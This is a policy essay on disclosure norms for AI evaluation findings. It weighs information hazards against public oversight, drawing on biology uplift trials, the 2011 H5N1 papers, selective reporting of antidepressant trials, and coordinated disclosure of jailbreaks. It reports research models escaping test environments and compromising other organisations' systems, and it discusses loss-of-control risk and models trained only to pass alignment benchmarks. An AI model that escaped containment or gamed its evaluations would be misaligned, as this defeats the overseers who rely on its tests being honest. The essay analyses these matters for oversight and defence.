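| Exact prompts | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million worse |
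| Score and general description | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million better |
| Score and general description, when nobody can fix the model | $0.5 million | None | $0.5 million worse |

Raising the damage to $100 billion would not change which option is better, because it scales both sides of the comparison equally. But a wrong choice would do a hundred times as much damage, and mistakes are likely because nobody can estimate very precisely how many readers are in the Goldilocks zone or how likely they are to succeed. If the general description helped 500 people instead of 50, publishing it would do more harm than good.

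An evaluator can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. When an attack could kill millions of people and the estimates are this poor, that is a strong reason to withhold the details at first. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the calculation counts only one benefit of publication, which is better defence against attacks.

### Evidence from biology

The added chance of success is the hardest number to estimate. The best evidence comes from biological uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model.

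*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave half the internet alone, and the other half the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off. Nobody taught either group the methods.

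Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement.

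The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of one group and 40% of the other would finish. Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few participants finished that one or two lucky ones could change the result. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously in the laboratory, but it can't reliably rule out a smaller benefit.

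The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with access to several models. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose a little over threefold. Almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

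Flawed plans, as well as clumsiness at the bench, held back the laboratory novices. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials for one task. They found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was about 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

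Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on long laboratory experience, not on measurements. If they are right, biosecurity experts should not rely on inexperience to stop an attacker who has good instructions, which strengthens the case for withholding those instructions.

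These researchers tested what a model adds, not what a published finding adds. But the laboratory trial suggests that a published jailbreak would have made little difference in mid-2025 to people like its participants. They used models with the filters off, so they already had much of what a perfect jailbreak would have given them, and most still failed.

A guide to getting better answers from the models might have helped more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25% and a model by itself scored 49%. The novices left much of the models' ability unused, and a detailed account of elicitation could teach people like them to use it.

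### What the uplift researchers withheld

Zhang and colleagues described their paper as a potential attention hazard. They published combined results and left out any operational detail that could help someone do harm. They decided to publish because concealing the evidence would have made it harder for governments and biosecurity experts to prepare.

An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the laboratory trial and authorised publication. Two of the funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had one representative on the board. The Forum is the developers' industry body, so it had a voice in whether a study of their models appeared, although there is no sign that it asked for cuts. Hong and colleagues released their statistical plan and analysis code, but did not list the participants' conversations among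 the public materials. Rodriguez and colleagues needed those conversations for their reanalysis, which suggests that a second team with access to sensitive records can correct a published result without the records being released to everyone.

Reflection AI's precautions weakened its study. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the virus behind a historical pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a comparable open model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, while one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. But no group worked with only the internet, so the trial could not directly measure how much the models helped. For biosecurity, the one high scorer in ten also matters more than a median of zero.

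The experts who wrote the marking scheme also left out several key indicators of a good plan so that the scheme would not itself be an information hazard. As a result, the scores did not cover those parts of the plans. The experts could have marked the plans against a complete private scheme and published a shorter version, which would have kept the same information from attackers without making the measurement worse.

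### Why the balance varies by field

Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe's central argument is that fields differ so much in this respect that researchers in one should not borrow another's disclosure habits. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker a chance to fix them.

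Those arguments work well for software. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. None of this was true of a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, which a computer security researcher published in 2003. It let someone with one ordinary key work out the key to every door, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

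Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of publication helping attackers more than defenders. Publishing a centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter. In biology, the balance depends on the disease, since a paper on making a virus more dangerous helps defenders less when nobody can make a vaccine against that virus.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

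They were considering research papers about how to build AI, but evaluators' findings are more varied. A jailbreak in a model that runs on the developer's own servers resembles a software flaw, because one company can fix it for everyone. Correct instructions for growing a pathogen should be classed with biology findings, whichever model produced them.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest to fix after release, and in this respect they resemble the master-key locks. When OpenAI fixes a jailbreak in ChatGPT, all users get the fix at once. The developer of a downloadable model can release a new version but cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Anyone who wants the old behaviour can keep the old copy or retrain it to remove the safeguards.

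The most harmful findings to publish are also different for open models. A jailbreak prompt adds little, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing altogether. Instructions for making the model better at a dangerous task add more, and they stay useful for as long as anyone has a copy of the model. It therefore mattered that OpenAI did its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before the release, when it could still have kept the weights private.

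Evaluators don't need any company's permission to publish findings about models that nobody can fix, so they use their own judgement about what to publish. Contracts therefore mostly restrict findings about models that the developer could fix.

Reflection AI defends its release of Beam on the basis of marginal risk, arguing that Beam adds nothing material to the danger of biological weapons compared with similar open models. Someone publishing a hazardous finding could likewise argue that readers could get as much from another source. The argument is reasonable for a single release if the comparison is accurate. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no developer ever had to justify. Asking what policy the whole field should follow, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, would take that total into account.

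Reflection also argues that open weights make AI safer because researchers can inspect a model and find its vulnerabilities. Findings about an open model can improve its successors and prompt defences elsewhere, such as better screening of DNA orders, so the harm avoided is seldom zero, although it was zero in the last row of the invented example. These defences take longer to put in place than a patch to a hosted model.

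### The bird flu papers of 2011

Biologists have already tried to publish a dangerous result without its methods. By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. That September, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar results. The US government had funded both projects, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

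The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed the papers. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal authority to block them or require changes. In December it recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous and that the board's main reason was that the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the security risk. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that scientists had no precedent for withholding the results of approved, publicly funded research at such a late stage.

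*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites experts who disagreed about how much damage the virus could do. Some thought the official death rate was too high because it counted only patients ill enough to reach hospital, while others defended the figure.

The board planned to give authorised researchers the full details of the methods. Its chair said it had no intention of restricting people with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, in many countries, and then send them the methods securely. In January 2012, while the argument continued, flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

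*One Study, Two Paths* describes how the plan failed. A February meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to consider revised papers with more information about how easily the altered viruses spread. The board reversed itself and recommended publishing both papers in full. Its members now thought the research was less dangerous than it first seemed.

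Ken Berns, a member of the board, said another reason was that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for getting the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Controls on the research might also have undermined cooperation under the 1975 treaty that bans biological weapons. *Nature* published its paper on May 2, and *Science* published the other later.

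The practical problems alone may not have defeated redaction, since the board also changed its mind about the danger. But removing the methods from the papers was easier than creating a list of recipients, a secure way to reach them and an organisation to take responsibility for both, and nobody had prepared any of these before the papers arrived. Redaction also came too late to hide the idea, because Fouchier had announced his result before the board made its recommendation. The public argument then drew more attention to it.

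The details of a jailbreak in a hosted model are easier to restrict, because the developer is the main party that needs the prompts. A finding that a downloadable model gives good advice about pathogens is closer to the H5N1 papers, because the people who could act on it include other developers, DNA companies and health agencies in many countries. If the report were redacted, they would get the details only if someone had already arranged a way to send them.

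## What does the public lose when findings stay private?

Withholding a finding keeps it from attackers, but also from everyone else who could have used it, including customers, rival developers, legislators and other scientists. These readers need different things from evaluators' reports.

### What readers use reports for

Without a published report, outsiders have little basis for checking what a developer claims about its own model. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests the company ran itself or on assessors it picked.

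The hacking incidents of summer 2026 showed how much the public depends on AI companies to disclose such events. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), credits the companies for disclosing this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *Fortune*, add that if a company had kept quiet, no independent institution would have found out. That may be slightly too strong, since an organisation might notice an attack on its own systems. But it would still struggle to show that an AI model was responsible, let alone why the model did it.

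Evaluators make mistakes, and outsiders can find them only if the report describes the method. Manheim writes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that readers need to know, at a minimum, exactly what the evaluators did, who they were, how they did it and what the results were. Many AI firms publish less than that. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the published accounts of chemical and biological tests on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting framework called STREAM, to see which parts of the method each developer had included or omitted. Nobody outside the companies could have made that comparison if the accounts had stayed private.

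Private review catches some errors. For example, METR's advice on gpt-oss led OpenAI to correct a biology test. But METR was a single team, and OpenAI chose it and set the limits of its work.

Users need to know about a model's faults more than they need to know how researchers found them. A hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to patient records would want to know that the agent sometimes works around restrictions, but it wouldn't need the prompts that made the agent do so. Rival developers need more detail, because their own models may have the same fault. Meta disclosed its incident after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs. Those disclosures may have prompted Meta to search its own records, though the timing could be a coincidence.

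Many warnings come from people who have no contract with the AI company. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that policy debates focus on pre-release testing by companies and their contractors, and so overlook independent researchers. Independent researchers far outnumber those testers, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly when a new problem appears. Most of them have no private channel to the people at risk, so they warn users by publishing.

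Lawmakers are in a similar position to users, except that their mistakes affect everybody. Stanford HAI warns in a guide for policymakers that governments and others already base important decisions about regulation, funding and deployment on questionable readings of benchmark results. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. The test may be sound, but a legislator needs to know what it measured to see that these claims go beyond it. The US government can presumably still learn what its own testers at CAISI find, but other legislatures cannot, now that the center's reports have stopped.

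Finally, a public finding should give a company a reason to act. Customers may leave and regulators may ask questions, neither of which happens after a private email.

### How companies responded to published findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tests that last hope. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They picked out 211 that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible safety hazard under the developers' published safety policies.

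The researchers set criteria for a significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. They could document some policy use by governments or other policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The share of warnings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%, but the study cannot measure how much lower. The team counted a response only if the company had made a specific change, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and had publicly attributed the change to the finding. A company that quickly fixed a jailbreak but never mentioned it would count as not having responded. Companies have some reason to keep quiet, because crediting an outsider means admitting that their own tests missed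 something. They had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

The study also can't show whether publication works, because every finding in the sample was public. Casper and his colleagues would have needed a comparison group of findings that evaluators had reported only in private, and outsiders don't know how many of those exist.

The result still gives some reason to doubt that exposure shames companies into acting. If it reliably did, one would expect companies to announce their fixes, because silence leaves them with the shame and no credit for the repair. The lack of announcements is also a loss to the public, since a user who has read about a flaw can't tell whether the current model still has it. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for responding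 to findings, repairing faults and following up. Publication may work much better when somebody has the authority to require companies to respond.

### Why an expert's verdict is not enough

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems will undermine human control or take it for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science is too young for the public to receive only a conclusion, as a company might propose, even if a competent evaluator has seen the evidence.

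There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to do this. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may have taught the model only to do well on those benchmarks. Most company claims about loss of control are too general to confirm or refute, and Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor who "verified" such claims would be endorsing a judgement call. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, likewise reported for NPR that many questions were open about the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

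Cotra argues that evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it saw, but they could interpret the evidence themselves instead of relying on METR's interpretation.

She expects competitors to benefit first from publication. Rival companies face social and legal obstacles to exchanging detailed information privately, so their researchers mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail for them to copy it. Scientists outside the industry could also join the argument about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publication would also expose evaluators to criticism,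 making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

That last argument applies to METR too, which makes it more persuasive than a demand that only the companies be more open. Cotra acknowledges that METR does not fully meet the standard. For its August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She attributes such limits to evaluators' lack of capacity and the need to redact intellectual property.

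The benefit to competitors will be the hardest to get. A developer can copy a safety method only from a detailed description, and Anthropic has cut details from METR's work that might help rivals move faster. But some details are more useful for safety than for speed. Describing how a company monitors its models for misbehaviour probably gives away less than describing how it trains them, so evaluators may do better to press for details about monitoring first.

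Cotra wrote her essay a few weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let evaluators in. The day before it appeared, Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. Access is only what the company lets an evaluator see. Someone who hears that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices learns that the employees might be able to find a problem, but not whether they looked for one, what they found or how sure they are.

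The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks embedded evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, what the company let them see, and the conditions of that access. It also asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's own staff. Publishing these disagreements would reveal few company secrets and tell readers a lot, because a single agreed verdict can hide a dispute that almost led to the opposite conclusion.

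### How selective publication misleads

Selective publication, in which favourable results appear and unfavourable ones don't, can badly mislead the public even when every published report is accurate.

In an invented example, 30% of new models are dangerous. Evaluators test half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. Of the models they test, they write unfavourable reports on 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The public sees every favourable report but never learns that the unfavourable ones exist.

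Out of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. Evaluators test 150 of the dangerous models and 350 of the safe ones. They write unfavourable reports on 120 of the dangerous models (80% of 150) and 35 of the safe models (10% of 350). They write favourable reports on the other 30 dangerous models and 315 safe models they tested.

| Outcome for 1,000 models (invented numbers) | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
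|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report, published | 30 | 315 | 9% |
| Unfavourable report, suppressed | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| No evaluation | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| Silence (suppressed report or no evaluation) | 270 | 385 | 41% |

A reader who sees no report on a model cannot tell whether evaluators never tested it or somebody suppressed the result. Of the 655 models without a report, 270 are dangerous, so the reader should put the chance of danger at about 41%, up from 30%. If an unfavourable report had appeared, the chance would have been 120 out of 155, or about 77%. Suppression therefore hides most of the warning, even from a reader who knows how often it happens.

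A less suspicious reader, seeing 345 reports that are all favourable, may make a worse mistake and conclude that evaluators rarely find problems, when 155 of the 500 evaluations (31%) found them. Suppression is also unfair to the developers of the 350 safe models that nobody tested, since readers now suspect those models because of what other companies have hidden.

In this example, a favourable report is still as reliable as it would be if every report were published. It becomes less reliable if a company can commission several evaluations and publish only the best one. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of a favourable report from one evaluator, but a 49% chance of at least one from three, assuming the evaluators make mistakes independently. A safe model almost always gets at least one from three. If every tested model went through three evaluations, the chance that a model with a favourable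 report was dangerous would rise from 9% to about 17%.

### Why silence does not give the company away

According to a well-known economic argument, suppression of this kind should fail. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. Sellers may stay silent, but they can't lie. If buyers assume a silent seller's product is average, any seller with a better product gains by revealing its quality. Once those sellers do, the average among the remaining silent sellers falls, so the best of them have a reason to reveal their quality too. This continues until only the sellers with the worst products are silent, and buyers can infer low quality from silence.

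The argument would hold in the example if evaluators tested every model and everyone knew it. They would then write unfavourable reports on 240 dangerous models and 70 safe ones. A reader who saw no report on a model would know it was one of these 310, and would put the chance that it was dangerous at 240 out of 310, or 77%. The reader would have reached the same estimate after seeing the unfavourable report, so the developer would gain nothing by suppressing it.

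Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers are unsure whether a seller has any information to reveal, a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. In the example, the 500 untested models make this possible and lower the estimate from 77% to 41%. Even if evaluators tested 90% of models, silence would raise the estimate only to about 65%.

An AI company can keep a bad finding private without arousing much suspicion, because a report may be missing for other reasons. The evaluator may have run out of time, or the report may contain so many trade secrets that the company would object to publication whatever the findings. Sometimes there was no test. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute in September. People in Britain might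 reasonably object to that decision, but the lack of a British report on the model would not mean that it had failed a test there. Companies that join an evaluation can sometimes withdraw quietly, as METR allowed them to do in a pilot project.

Outsiders could draw much firmer conclusions from the absence of a report if they knew which evaluations had begun. A public list of the models being tested and their evaluators would help attackers very little, and it would rule out the most common innocent explanation for a missing report, which is that no evaluation was started. Such a list would conflict with current practice, though, since METR sometimes conceals even from its own staff which developer's model it is testing.

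### Evidence from antidepressant trials

Nobody can measure how selectively AI evaluations are published, because nobody has a complete list of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such a list for drug trials. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support a new drug, along with how they will analyse it, and must later report the results to the agency.

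In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these records to find out what doctors were missing. They identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a published article on each trial. For the eight older drugs, they used FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

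The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as negative or questionable. To a doctor who read all the articles, 94% of the trials would have seemed positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The drugs also seemed more effective than they were. The average effect size, which measures the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data.

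The 11 misleading articles show that publication alone does not prevent selective reporting. Each presented a positive result as if measuring it had been the trial's main purpose, and nine left out the result that the researchers had originally planned to report. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that only nine were completely unpublished. Another 23 had appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and just 12% of such articles addressed the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. An AI company could similarly obscure a test that its model failed by averaging the result with those of several tests that it passed.

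Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the trials went unpublished because researchers and drug companies had failed to submit articles or because journals had rejected them. Each drug still did better than a placebo when the team included the unpublished trials, so the study does not show that antidepressants are useless, as Psychiatric News stressed. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that collected known examples, found selective reporting beyond antidepressants, in the treatment of 40 medical conditions.

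Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the trials that were not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. In the meantime, new rules had required researchers to register clinical trials and report their results. These rules may well explain some of the improvement, but only 15 of the newer trials were not positive, which is too few to be sure, and the newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones.

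These numbers don't transfer directly to AI. Drug companies sponsored trials of their own products, so those trials resemble a developer's in-house tests more than METR's reports. An independent evaluator with a reputation to protect might resist selective publication better. But AI evaluation has no agreed methods comparable to those of a drug trial, so evaluators and companies have more freedom to choose which results to emphasise.

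### Are private reports to the developer enough?

Arguably, most of the safety benefit comes from telling the developer, since only the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the release. The gpt-oss review supports this view, because OpenAI acted on about half of METR's recommendations before the public had heard of them. The Belfer study could also support it, since publishing findings rarely led to a documented fix. Anthropic takes a more moderate position. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

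The objection is largely right about a jailbreak in a model that runs on the company's own servers, since hardly anyone but the developer needs the prompt. The antidepressant case seems to support it too. The FDA saw all the data, including the trials that journals never published, and a writer in Slate argued that there was no evidence that the old procedures had led it astray. Perhaps patients were safe because a competent regulator had all the data.

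The FDA could refuse to approve a drug, but an AI evaluator who reports privately to a developer cannot block a model's release. The developer has to weigh the evaluator's warning against the cost of a delay, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. FDA approval also determined only whether a company could sell the drug. *In the Literature* (2009) points out that the doctors who prescribed the drugs and advised patients lacked the data that the agency's reviewers had. A doctor choosing between a pill and psychotherapy needed to know how well the pill worked, and the journals exaggerated its effectiveness. Businesses and public bodies that use AI face similar choices after a developer decides to release a model.

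Relying on private reports may also change what evaluators look for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that if evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, it will narrow to what developers need. A developer wants to know which faults to repair, but it has less reason to pay for a study of whether it kept its promises or whether its model is more dangerous than a rival's.

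One compromise is to let evaluators see everything in private but publish only an opinion, as financial auditors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists corporate financial statements among the things outsiders check more rigorously than AI. Investors can rely on an auditor's short opinion because auditors follow published standards, so two competent firms should reach much the same conclusion about the same accounts. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, competent AI evaluators might reach different conclusions about the same model.

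## Does coordinated disclosure, the norm for software flaws, work for AI models?

Coordinated disclosure is the standard compromise in computer security between keeping a flaw private and publishing it at once. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Security researchers designed this procedure for faults that a programmer can remove. Many people who want more openness about AI would like to copy it, but much of what evaluators learn about AI models does not concern faults of this kind.

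### The procedure for software

The finder of a software flaw reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software), with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor either explains why it disagrees or confirms the flaw and releases a fix to users. The finder publishes the details after users have had time to install the fix. If there is no fix by a deadline, commonly 90 days after the first report, the finder publishes then.

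Without a deadline for publication, a vendor can delay indefinitely, because a fix costs money and a flaw causes no embarrassment while it is secret. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed, so the team adopted deadlines (Project Zero, 2019).

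Vendors did much better with a deadline. By July 2025, only 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a patch. For ten years, vendors could also get 14 extra days if a fix was nearly ready. They fixed 238 of 1,927 flaws during those extra days, which suggests that many were timing their work to the deadline. These are Project Zero's own figures and have no comparison group, but the team also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its security updates.

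Project Zero thinks publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm, for two reasons. Its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, so an attacker still has to do a lot more work, and anyone able to do that work could probably find a different flaw. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team publishes the details immediately, reasoning that a vendor who doesn't consider something a security problem has no need to keep it secret.

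AI has led Project Zero to shorten the time it gives vendors to fix software flaws before it publishes them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on November 13 that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Attackers with language models find the same flaws sooner and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days that Project Zero used to allow for installing a patch no longer protect users. The team chose to shorten the period in stages because vendors warned that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible.

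Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws it finds in other people's software, and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws it reports from January 2027. Anthropic similarly reasons that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

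### Applying the procedure to AI models

OpenAI is the obvious company to tell about a jailbreak in ChatGPT, because it runs the model and can change it. But the same prompt may work on Claude and Gemini too. If a researcher tells only OpenAI and publishes after OpenAI fixes the flaw, the other developers learn about it when attackers do. Companies that build products on a model may also need a warning, especially if they run their own copies.

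Confirming a flaw is also harder in an AI model than in ordinary software. A program given the same faulty input will usually fail in the same way. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) focused mainly on memory errors, partly because software tools can verify them reliably. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model had reported in the Firefox browser proved to be real. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a flaw in its safeguards may be a matter of how often they fail.

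Suppose a jailbreak works in 8% of attempts. A developer that tries it ten times has a 43% chance of never seeing it work (0.92 to the tenth power), and might honestly reply that it cannot reproduce the problem. The developer would need 36 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore has to state how many times the finder tried the prompt and how often it worked.

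The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a flaw has been fixed. Suppose the developer retrains the model and the prompt's success rate falls from 8% to 0.5%. A user who happens on the prompt once will now rarely see it work, but an attacker who can try it 200 times still has a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account. A fix may also block one wording of the prompt but not a paraphrase. The finder and the developer would have to agree on what success rate counts as fixed, and Stanford HAI observed in 2025 that generative AI had no well-established norms for disclosing flaws.

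Project Zero's new rule bases publication on dates alone, which avoids arguments over whether a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich says that question was always hard to settle, particularly for code that runs on a vendor's own machines, where outsiders can't inspect it. Most frontier models run this way, so a rule based on dates would be easier to apply to AI than one based on fixes, but it would sometimes make a working jailbreak public.

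Publishing a working jailbreak is harder to defend than publishing an unfixed software bug, because a jailbreak prompt may be a complete attack, whereas an attacker who reads a bug report normally still has to build most of one. At the disclosure deadline, finders could publish that the flaw exists, how often the jailbreak worked and what the developer did about it, while withholding the prompt until it stops working.

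Hosted models do have an advantage over ordinary software. The finder doesn't have to wait for users to install a patch, and attackers can't reverse-engineer a patch to see what it changed.

Developers cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so a waiting period before publication is useful mainly if it gives other defenders, such as companies that make DNA to order, time to prepare. But a researcher who follows the software procedure tells only the vendor, so those defenders would not know during the 90-day wait that they needed to prepare.

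A dangerous capability may not be a flaw. A model that gives expert advice about pathogens probably learned to do so from the same material that makes it useful to biologists. The developer can restrict access but may have no mistake in the model to correct, so a deadline for a fix has little meaning. An evaluator has no patch to wait for before publishing a capability score, and a weapon recipe would still be unsafe to publish after any delay.

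### A disclosure system for AI flaws

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes adapting coordinated disclosure to general-purpose AI. The proposal aims to improve how researchers report flaws. Many who find flaws never report them, so companies cannot fix them, and others tell only one of the affected developers, according to Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which has campaigned for legal protection for researchers.

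The proposal has three main parts: a standard form for reporting flaws with clear rules for testing, a safe harbour for researchers, and a central hub that would collect reports and pass them to everyone affected. Two of the co-authors work for HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies. Cohen and Sherrets say in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that companies should treat disclosure as the default, as many already do in computer security. HackerOne would presumably get more business if AI companies followed this advice, but it also has long experience with coordinated disclosure.

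The reporting form is the easiest part to adopt because nobody has to give up any power to use it. It could include fields for the model version, the number of attempts and the success rate, which would prevent many disputes about whether a flaw exists.

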